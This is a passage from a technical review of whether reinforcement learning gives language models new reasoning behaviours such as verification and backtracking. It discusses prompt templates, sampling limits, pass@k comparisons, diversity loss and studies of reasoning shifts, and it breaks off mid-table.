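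These base models differ in size, pretraining data and much else, so the table doesn't show which difference matters. Zeng and colleagues got clearer evidence by varying the starting point of a single model. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning. With 100 steps of fine-tuning, the rates of verification, backtracking and enumeration peaked lower during reinforcement learning than in the run from the base model. With 500 steps, verification and enumeration declined markedly in the later stages of reinforcement learning. Short solutions rarely include checks or corrections, so fine-tuning on them probably left fewer reflective responses for reinforcement learning to reward.

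*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for problem-solving ability. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas the same training after fine-tuning on worked solutions mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

### What the prompt does to the baseline

The base model's score depends heavily on the prompt template. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math models on five maths benchmarks with no template, Qwen's own template and the R1 template. They also trained both models by reinforcement learning with the Qwen template. The table gives average accuracy.

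| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Base model, Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Base model, no template | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.1% | 51.4% |

After training, the 7B model scored 24.9 percentage points higher than the base model with the same template, but only 13.2 points higher than the base model at its best. Nearly half of the apparent improvement therefore only recovered performance that the base model lost when using the template, and the same is true of the smaller model. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions followed directly by answers, which would make a bare question the format closest to their pretraining data.

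In a separate experiment, they trained the 1.5B model with each of the three templates. With a suitable set of questions, every version reached roughly 40%. A researcher could therefore have credited reinforcement learning with a gain of about 7 points or about 32, depending on the template, even though the trained models were about equally good.

The same problem can affect counts of behaviours, because a model that handles its prompt poorly is unlikely to check its work. Zeng and colleagues used a plain prompt for four of their weaker models and a prompt in the format of Qwen's chat models for the others, including DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, which are from other companies. In one published example, the untrained DeepSeek-Math-7B writes a garbled instruction to itself, then a stray marker from the chat template, and then a list of numbers that doesn't address the question. Some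 of the low starting ratios may therefore result from an unfamiliar prompt format.

This probably isn't the whole explanation for Mistral-Small-24B. Before any reinforcement learning it scored 78.6% on GSM8K and 43.6% on 500 MATH problems, so it must have seriously attempted many questions. But a claim that a behaviour was absent would be much stronger if the base model had failed to show it under several prompts, including a bare question. The pilot partly addressed this by choosing the best template for each model, though the choice was based on how well the model followed instructions, not how much it reflected.

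Temperature needs the same care. For their table of accuracies, Zeng and colleagues tested most base models without random sampling and the trained models at a temperature of 1. That may be fair for accuracy, since many base models do best without randomness, but it would bias a comparison of reflection, because in the pilot, base models reflected more at higher temperatures.

### How rare is absent?

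The same data can make a behaviour look present or almost absent, depending on whether a study counts questions or responses. As explained earlier, a behaviour found in 5% of responses is found in 34% of questions if a question counts when any of its eight responses shows the behaviour. Liu and colleagues count questions and Zeng and colleagues count responses, so part of the contrast between V3-Base and Mistral-Small-24B could come from this.

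Even a count of exactly zero only sets an upper limit on the true rate. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of responses, the probability of seeing it in none of n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a behaviour doesn't appear in 50 responses, its true rate could still be about 6%. That upper limit falls to 0.6% after 500 responses and 0.06% after 5,000. Several responses to the same question give less information than the same number of responses to different questions, because some questions prompt checking and others don't. With eight responses to each of 500 questions, the upper limit is 0.075% if all 4,000 responses are independent, but 0.6% if responses to the same question always behave alike.

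No sample can bring the limit down to zero. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) notes that finite sampling can't distinguish a zero probability of a correct solution from a very small one. Qu instead asks whether the model produces a correct solution often enough for training to find it within a realistic number of attempts. The same test works for behaviours, so we can call a behaviour absent in practice if the model produces it too rarely for training to find it within that number of attempts.

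In Zeng and colleagues' training runs, each batch contains 1,024 problems with eight responses each, or 8,192 responses. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.6% could escape a test of 500 responses, yet it would appear about 49 times in the first batch. If those responses were right more often than others to the same problems, training would immediately start to make the behaviour more common. To a researcher, it would then seem to emerge during training, even though the model had been producing it dozens of times per batch from the start. A behaviour with a rate of one in a million would appear about once in 122 batches, so a run of 100 steps might well never include it.

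A base-model test should therefore use at least as many responses as one training batch contains, and preferably several times as many. For rare behaviours, it also needs a detector with very few false positives.

### Sudden or gradual

"Emergence" often suggests a jump as well as something new, as it has in research on model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

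Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model has to get L tokens right to score a point, and gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ pᴸ

With five tokens, raising p from 50% to 70% to 90% takes accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. The two increases in p are equal, but the second raises accuracy by three times as much as the first. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that small models which had seemed to score zero were above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which give all-or-nothing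 credit.

Reasoning behaviours could produce the same illusion. A strict judge might label a passage as backtracking only if the model identifies a failure, drops the approach and tries another. If these three steps are independent and the probability of each rises from 20% to 50% to 80%, the share of responses with all three rises from 0.8% to 12.5% to 51%.

An ordinary plot of a rare behaviour can also make steady growth look abrupt. Suppose training doubles the odds of a behaviour every ten steps, from a starting rate of 0.1%:

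| Training step | 0 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 11.4% | 50.6% | 89.1% |

The line stays near the bottom of the chart for the first 50 steps and then rises steeply, even though the training did not change. Plotting the logarithm of the odds would give a straight line. Checkpoints 50 steps apart, as in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's study, would leave only three points on this curve: 0.1%, 3.1% and 50.6%. Zeng and colleagues tested every five steps, which makes it much easier to tell a sudden jump from a fast but gradual rise.

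Later work has found jumps that don't depend on the metric:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams and found a tipping point in pretraining loss. It remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice.
- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes experiments by Gu and colleagues on learning facts from a mixture of biographies and web text. Sharp transitions with model size and with the share of biographies showed up even in validation loss, which is continuous.
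- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that occurred at the same time in several continuous measures.

So coarse metrics are a common cause of apparent jumps, but not the only one. These studies all concern pretraining, and they don't show whether reflection appears suddenly during reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can itself cause a sudden change in a model's responses. In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Countdown puzzle with a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct one. Until step 88, the model mostly learned to stop in time and to format its answer, and its responses got shorter. Then it began to earn the larger reward more often by making more attempts per response, and its responses got much longer. The base model already retried before training,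 and the model began to do so more at step 88 because correctness had replaced formatting as the easiest part of the reward to improve.

### When the pretraining data is known

Sampling can show that a base model reflects, but not where it learned to do so. In a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI says that V3-Base's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI models. It adds, much as sceptics had argued, that the model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to identify and improve.

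To rule out such exposure, DeepSeek-AI also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps it scored 22.3% on AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek-AI concludes that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy without examples from earlier reasoning models, but weak evidence about new behaviours, because it consists of accuracy scores and the comparison is not with the base model. Qwen2-Math-7B could also have learned to correct itself from human writing, since people were posting phrases like "wait, that's wrong" on maths forums long before o1.

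Some researchers avoid the problem by controlling what the model learns before reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on open datasets. These included up to three collections of worked solutions with recognisable formats, two in code and one in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K then made each model settle on one format, usually within the first pass through the questions. In one run, the format that became dominant started at 28% of responses, while another started at 62%.

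The format that became dominant was usually the most accurate one. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the rival format in pretraining, however, that format became dominant instead, and the model ended up less accurate. In a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary language became dominant despite starting as the rarest of the three formats. A rare behaviour can therefore become dominant without being new. The study tracked formats, though, so it can't rule out new reasoning behaviours within the dominant format.

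*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which reasoning strategies a model learned before reinforcement learning. The task was arithmetic modulo 11, with invented symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems gave a starting value and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting value. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to work forwards, to work backwards, or to use one of the two at random, and then applied reinforcement learning on harder problems.

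All three models began with about 80% accuracy on the easier problems. On the harder ones, the forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%. The model that knew both strategies reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which to use for which kind of problem. None of the models developed a new strategy. Fine-tuning for 20 passes over solutions in a fixed style may have made a new strategy unlikely, so this is better evidence about how models learn to select among known strategies than about whether they can invent new ones.

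When Krishnamurthy and colleagues changed the share of training problems that suited forward reasoning to 75% or 90%, the share of forward responses rose to match. They suggest that backtracking may have become more common in models such as R1-Zero for a similar reason: training leads a model to the strategies that suit the training problems, and the visible signs of those strategies then appear more often. If so, how often a trained model backtracks depends partly on the problems its developers chose, and two runs from the same base model could give quite different ratios.

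*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested how much prior exposure to a setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can extend its skills there. The study pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems and varied how often the simplest problems appeared in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Half of the later reinforcement learning used the second setting. When that setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, the models failed to carry their skills over to it. At 1%, they succeeded even on problems that needed 20 operations, although they had seen only two-operation problems in that setting during pretraining.

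This helps to reconcile the two camps. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could extend what a model solves, but only when pretraining had supplied the basic pieces and the training problems were just beyond the model's reach. Even with the pieces, some small models in Qu's experiments failed to improve. They could reliably carry out every step of a task, but they never produced a complete solution for training to reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions, they could occasionally succeed, and reinforcement learning could then produce large gains. By analogy, a base model might be able to test an answer and to start again, but never do one after the other. Once the combination had appeared a few times, reinforcement learning could make it common, though a word count might already have recorded both parts as present. Neither study counted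 verification or backtracking, so the 1% figure can't be applied to their results.

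## Pass@k and whether training extends what a model can solve

Training might make a behaviour that the base model already shows common enough to solve new problems, but many researchers doubt this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the base model can already produce the trained model's solutions, and that training only makes the successful ones more likely. On this view, the trained model is right more often on its first try but can't solve any new problems. The usual test is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k responses has the right final answer.

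### Definition and predictions

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its pass@k on that problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Drawing only k responses per problem gives a noisy result, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct response. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four responses, and 15 of them contain no correct response, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. Putting the observed accuracy of 25% into the first formula would give 68%. Estimates made that way are too low on average, while the counting formula is unbiased.

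If training only reweights existing solutions, the trained model should lead at k = 1 and the base model should catch up as k grows, because many tries make up for a low success rate. The base model can overtake the trained model if training makes some rare successes rarer. If training extends what the model can solve, a gap should remain at large k. The table shows how the base model can overtake the trained model with two problems.

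| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 80% | 0.2% | 40.1% | 61.3% |

A crossing like this shows that training made some problems harder for the model. Training may still have made other problems solvable, since gains and losses cancel in the average. Even if the trained model is ahead at k = 128, the base model might catch up at k = 10,000. As with rare behaviours, no amount of sampling can distinguish a problem the base model can't solve from one it solves very rarely.

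### Opposite results from one family of experiments

Zeng and colleagues found that Mistral-Small-24B, after training, stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead of its base model for k up to 128, averaged over AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another American school competition. They conclude that training did more than rerank the base model's answers. The two tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so a 13-point gap amounts to roughly eight to ten questions.

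Yue and colleagues tested four other models from the same project, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B and from Llama-3.1-8B. On all six maths benchmarks, the base models overtook the trained ones as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and maths questions, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. They found the same pattern in code and in maths problems with pictures. They didn't test Mistral-Small-24B, so both results can be right.

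They also compared which problems each model solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model never solved.

Their evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is weaker. It rests on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over the text's tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's responses were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own more typical responses. But a single one-in-a-million step in a 1,000-token response raises perplexity by only about 1.4%, so an unusual decision to abandon an approach would barely change it.

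Results on some other tasks suggest that training can extend what a model can solve. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train a vision-language model to find paths through mazes. It reports that the base model solved none of the harder mazes at k = 512, while the trained model succeeded about 10% of the time on mazes with two turns. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found lasting gains in competitive programming for AceReason-Nemotron-7B, whose starting model had learned to imitate R1.

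### Are the crossings real?

Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same responses, so one chance result can make a trained model appear to trail its base model over a long range of k. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore required statistical evidence that the trained model leads at one k and trails at a larger one. Yang retested the four models that Yue and colleagues had used, on a different set of 1,000 problems. All four pairs of curves crossed between k = 25 and k = 74, but only the Qwen2.5-7B pair met the standard, and it did so narrowly and no longer met it after a correction for the number of tests. The other three crossings may still be real, since a loss of one or two points can take thousands of problems to confirm.

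Results from small tests need particular caution. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that training doesn't expand what the model can solve. On a 30-question test, that drop in pass@64 would mean the model solved one fewer question.

Yang also ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems, with a length cap of about 32,000 tokens. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, began 8 and 11 points ahead of their shared starting model and ended about two points behind at k = 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. On the earlier problem set, the result for DeepScaleR depended on the cap, because lower caps cut off more of the starting model's responses. The curves didn't cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed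 with support at 32,000.

At k = 128, both small models failed on 33 problems that the starting model solved at least once. The two-point deficits imply that they solved only 11 or 12 that the starting model didn't. Difficulty alone didn't determine which problems they lost. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 tries and the other in none.

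Among the zero RL cases in the table, only the trained Mistral-Small-24B clearly stays ahead of its base model on maths answers.

| Study | Starting model | Task | Largest k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Mistral-Small-24B | AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 | 128 | Trained model stays ahead |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 14B, 32B; Llama-3.1-8B | Six maths benchmarks | 128 to 1,024 | Base model overtakes |
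| *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* | Image-and-text model | Harder mazes | 512 | Only the trained model solves any |
| Wen and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Competitive programming | 1,024 | Trained model ahead on most test versions |
| Yang | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,060 maths problems | 128 | Starting model overtakes |
| Yang | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,060 maths problems | 128 | No clear loss |
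| Yang | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3,000 maths problems | 4,096 | Base model overtakes near k = 200 |

### Loss of diversity

Rewarding correct answers makes some problems unsolvable for the model, probably because training concentrates probability on a few answers. In the four GRPO runs in the table's last row, Yang found that the number of different answers per problem fell from 18.2 to about 4, while the share of responses giving the most common answer rose from 51% to about 84%. This raises accuracy when the most common answer is right, but rare correct answers can disappear when it is wrong. The net loss was small, however. At k = 4,096, the trained models solved only 10 to 17 fewer problems out of 3,000 than the base model, and the margin of error included zero.

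Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight responses to a problem is right, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's responses less varied. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH problems and tested it on two harder benchmarks. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

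*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes instead that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. Chen and colleagues' run got worse with more training, though 140 steps may be too few to test the idea. ProRL is a better test because its developers set out to train for much longer than usual, and it still lost more solvable problems than it gained.

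Averaging also obscures gains. On three benchmarks, Chen and colleagues' base model failed 265 problems in all 256 tries. After training, the model solved 38 of these at least once, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model could. Many of the gains may be luck. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and only one of the two models' 512 responses is correct, that response is equally likely to come from either model. Only three of the 38 gains had five or more correct responses, compared with 32 of the 152 losses, so the losses are better established.

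In another experiment, the same researchers trained only on problems where all eight responses were wrong, and penalised those responses. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Since this training never rewarded a correct response, it probably worked by moving probability from common wrong answers to rarer answers. Training can therefore raise pass@k at large k without teaching a new method.

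Pass@k is also a poor measure of diversity, because it depends only on how often the model is right. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a small instruction-tuned model either with GRPO or by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct solutions. GRPO reduced the number of different answers per problem by 1.3 and fine-tuning increased it by about 0.6, but pass@32 was about 97% for both. The wording of correct solutions was also about 15% less varied after GRPO.

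### Lucky guesses and CoT-Pass@K

At large k, a model can pass by guessing. If it reaches the right answer to a problem through bad reasoning 2% of the time, it has a 92% chance of at least one success at k = 128. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce a correct answer for 64% of the problems on average at k = 1,024, the largest k that Yue and colleagues used there.

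They checked for this by reading responses to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model gave at least one response with correct reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K and 5 of 6 from AIME. But correct reasoning is hard to judge. One base-model solution that they print as an example of a correct one, to a problem about the belongings of 900 residents, contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later uses 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right.

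Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K to deal with guessing. It counts a response only if both the final answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for k up to 1,024, but it showed no clear lasting gain on MATH, AMC 2023 or Minerva.

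The result depends on the judge, and a large k magnifies the effect of its errors. If 2% of responses reach the right answer by bad reasoning and the judge accepts a tenth of these, the chance that it accepts at least one is 0.2% for a single response but 87% at k = 1,024. Such errors would help the base model catch up, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. The greater risk is that the judge rejects sound but untidy reasoning from the base model. Wen and colleagues read cases where the judge had rejected every response with a correct answer to a problem, and they agreed with its objections. That makes the gap fairly credible for this pair of models on two tests of 30 questions each.

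Guessing can't explain every case where the base model catches up. Yue and colleagues also saw base models overtake trained ones on programming problems, where it is almost impossible to pass the set of tests by luck.

### Giving the base model a fair test

A base model gets no credit for a problem it can solve if it fails to stop or to present its answer in the expected format. In Yang's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to stop in 78% of its responses, and the model trained from it led at every k up to 128, with its lead growing from 26 points to 38. If only 22% of responses can be scored, and whether a response can be scored is unrelated to its quality, the base model needs about 4.5 times as many tries to reach the pass@k it would have if every response could be scored. A lasting gap may therefore mean only that k was too small to make up for the unusable responses. Chen and colleagues reduced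 the formatting problem by accepting a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response, which raised the base model's scores on every benchmark.

The prompt can have the same effect. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B with a prompt that switched off the model's existing thinking mode. They then tested 50 problems that the starting model had failed in 64 tries. With 192 new tries and thinking still off, the starting model reached the right answer on 48% of them, but with valid reasoning on only 16%. The trained model reached 52% on the stricter measure, an apparent gain of 36 points. But the starting model reached 50% when the researchers switched thinking on and doubled the length cap, so most of the apparent gain was an ability that the prompt had suppressed. This shows that CoT-Pass@K needs a fair prompt as much as ordinary pass@k does, but the result comes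 from one small model after 100 training steps and doesn't show that the gap found by Wen and colleagues has the same cause.

### Which behaviour solved the problem?

Pass@k counts solved problems and contains no information about how the model solved them. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time by direct calculation has the same pass@k, at every k, as one that solves it 10% of the time by backtracking.

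Training can make a behaviour more frequent without extending what the model can solve. In Llama-3.1-8B, training made verification and enumeration more common, yet Yue and colleagues found that the base model still overtook the trained one at large k. So although Mistral-Small-24B verified much more often and solved more problems after training, the increase in verification may not explain the improvement.

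Conversely, a model could solve more problems by calculating more accurately, with no change in how often it checks its work. Reading the successful responses to newly solved problems would show which behaviours they contain, but not whether those behaviours helped.

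## Whether responses with the behaviour are more accurate

Responses in which a model reconsiders its work are often less accurate than responses in which it doesn't. This can happen even if reconsidering never does any harm, because models tend to reconsider more on hard questions. Suppose a model gives 100 responses to easy questions and 100 to hard ones:

| | With reflection | Without reflection |
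|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 9 of 10 right (90%) | 81 of 90 right (90%) |
| Hard questions | 18 of 60 right (30%) | 8 of 40 right (20%) |
| All questions | 27 of 70 right (39%) | 89 of 130 right (68%) |

Reflection makes no difference to accuracy on the easy questions and adds 10 percentage points on the hard ones, but the pooled figures make reflection look very harmful. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The pooled comparison mostly measures difficulty, because 86% of the reflective responses are to hard questions, compared with 31% of the others. The usual solution is to compare responses to the same question and then average the differences.

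### Comparing responses to the same question

Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy of R1-Zero's responses with and without reflection. They took the MATH questions on which the model had reflected in at least one of eight responses, and drew 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Liu and colleagues leave open whether reflection helps the model to explore during training.

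This result also means that reflective responses were more accurate on slightly more than half of the questions. If reflection had no effect, chance alone would produce a gain on about half. Ties complicate this comparison, because a question that R1-Zero always answers correctly counts as showing no gain, and R1-Zero solved most MATH questions. The result is therefore compatible with either no effect or a modest benefit, although people often cite it as evidence that reflection is useless.

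A count of questions also ignores how large and how uncertain each difference is. If only five of the 100 responses to a question contain reflection, and the true accuracy is 80% with or without it, the measured difference in accuracy between the two groups has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The average difference across questions, with a margin of error, would be more informative.

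### Reasoning shifts in a million responses

In January 2026, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro published a much larger comparison. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle where you slide vehicles around a grid to free one car. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths. All three models were already instruction-tuned, so this was not zero RL training. At each checkpoint, the models gave eight responses to every problem at each of four temperatures, just over a million in total.

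GPT-4o labelled the reasoning shifts. A response counted as having a shift only if it contained an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "this fails because", followed by a material change of plan. On 20 test responses, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority vote of human readers (kappa 0.79). But the average kappa between two human readers was only 0.42, so people often disagreed about what counts as a shift, and 20 responses are too few to show how reliable GPT-4o's labels are.

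The cue requirement may also hide some shifts. The researchers had people read 100 maths responses that contained no cue, and the readers found no shifts. By the rule of three from earlier, the true rate among such responses could still be up to 3%. A rate of 3% would roughly double the number of shifts in the smallest model's maths responses.

Overall, 6.31% of responses contained a shift. Far fewer cases met the study's three conditions for an "Aha!" moment, described earlier. Each condition has a default threshold of 0.125, or one in eight. With eight responses per checkpoint, a problem therefore qualifies only if the model never solved it or changed strategy on it at any earlier checkpoint, and responses with a shift are now more than 12.5 percentage points more accurate than all responses together. Looser thresholds made little difference. With the best settings from a search, at most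 0.57% of the combinations of problem and checkpoint in the smallest model's maths responses counted as "Aha!" moments.

A model that has thoroughly learned to solve a problem by backtracking can fail the accuracy condition. If all eight of its responses shift strategy and all eight are right, the responses with a shift are exactly as accurate as its responses overall, so this clear success doesn't count.

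A response can also meet the condition by luck. In each of the four maths examples that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro print, only one of the eight responses contained a shift, and it was the only correct one. The recorded gain of 87.5 points therefore comes from a single response. The rarity of these moments is little evidence of whether ordinary shifts help. Testing that requires directly comparing the accuracy of responses with and without shifts.

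### What remains after controlling for the problem

Across all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses, 2.57% of those with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of the rest. About 83% of the responses with a shift came from Rush Hour, a puzzle the model almost never solved. Without Rush Hour, the figures are about 15% and 28%. The puzzle therefore explains why the accuracy of responses with a shift looks so low, and why the others seem six times as accurate instead of about twice. A gap of about 13 points remains without it, nearly all of it from maths.

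The researchers fitted a regression with a separate term for each problem to distinguish the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the problem. The table gives their maths results, averaged over temperatures and checkpoints.

| Model | Responses with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without | Raw gap | Gap with problem controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 points | −8.3 points |
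| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 points | −8.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |

The adjustment removes more than half of each raw gap, which suggests that difficulty accounted for much of it. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the adjusted gap averages over all problems, including those that a model always or never solves, where a shift can make no difference. After the adjustment, shifts were still associated with lower accuracy in all three models.

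The size of the adjusted gap is less certain for the smallest model. When the researchers analysed each temperature separately, that model's gap was 6.2 points at a temperature of 0.7 but about one point or less at the three lower temperatures. The gap in the two larger models was between about 4 and 8 points at every temperature.

The crossword results are inconsistent. In one table, 20.1% of responses with a shift are correct, compared with 9.6% of those without one, but the difference falls to 3 points and is statistically unclear after controlling for the problem. In another table, which covers the same number of crossword responses, responses with a shift are 6.2 points less accurate.

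### When the attempt is already failing

Comparing responses to the same problem removes differences in difficulty, but a model may change its plan mostly in attempts that have already gone wrong. Suppose it makes 100 attempts at one problem. In 50 of them it makes no mistake, never changes its plan, and gets 45 right. In the other 50 it makes a mistake early on. It changes its plan in 30 of these and gets 12 right, and keeps the same plan in 20 and gets 2 right. Changing the plan raises the chance of recovering from a mistake from 10% to 40%. Yet responses that change plan are right 40% of the time, while those that don't are right 67% of the time. Controlling for the problem can't correct this, because all 100 attempts are at the same one.

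The prompts in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's study made this more likely. The crossword prompt instructed the model to reconsider if any of its checks failed, beginning with the sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider." The maths prompt instructed it to repeat its steps if it found an error. A model that followed these instructions would change its plan mainly when its first plan was failing.

The maths prompt also imposed a hard limit of 750 tokens. A model that abandons its first plan halfway through a response has few tokens left to complete a second, so shifts could lower accuracy here even if the new plan was better. The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the test conditions held it back. With the same style of prompt, it got only about 53% of its MATH answers right, but it solved 96.3% of 1,000 MATH problems in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025).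 A tight token limit could explain the difference, as could the strict matching of answers.

The paper also gives conflicting shift rates for R1. The text reports shifts in 0.00–0.25% of maths responses, or at most 10 responses per temperature, while a table covering the same five temperatures reports 4.70–5.17%, or about 200 per temperature. The text treats the estimates of accuracy after a shift as unstable because there are so few shifts, but with 200 they would be fairly precise. In the table, responses with a shift are more than 30 points less accurate than those without one at every temperature.

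A comparison of detectors shows a similar conflict. A loose detector, which flags any cue word, found shifts in 1.2% of the smallest model's maths responses at a temperature of 0.7. The main analysis should have found no more than that, because it requires a change of plan as well as a cue, but it found them in 2.17%. These discrepancies make the exact rates unreliable, although the negative association in maths appears in every version of the GPT-4o labels.

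Finally, the maths models improved little in training, and the Rush Hour model hardly at all, so training had little chance to make their changes of strategy more productive. The study is good evidence that spontaneous shifts don't predict success in these models, but it doesn't show that shifts cause failure.

### Asking for a second attempt

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested reconsideration that they triggered themselves. After each response, they queried the model again with the same settings and added, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points over 320,000 pairs of responses. The gain was 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour.

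This avoids the problem of attempts that were already failing, because every response gets a second attempt. Drawing another response wouldn't change average accuracy on its own, so the change must have come from the added text or the extra work. But reconsideration may not be the cause, because the added text also asks the model to think step by step, which can improve answers by itself. A second query with only that instruction would have helped to separate the two effects.

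When reconsideration was triggered in the larger models, accuracy rose by 5.97 points for Qwen2.5-7B but fell by 4.19 points for Llama-3.1-8B, each tested on a subset of its responses. These mixed results contrast with the abstract's claim that triggered reconsideration "reliably improves accuracy".

A second attempt can correct wrong answers and spoil right ones. If the first attempt has accuracy a, the second corrects a share r of the wrong answers, and it spoils a share s of the right ones, then

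change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s

The published counts allow both shares to be calculated for MATH-500:

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
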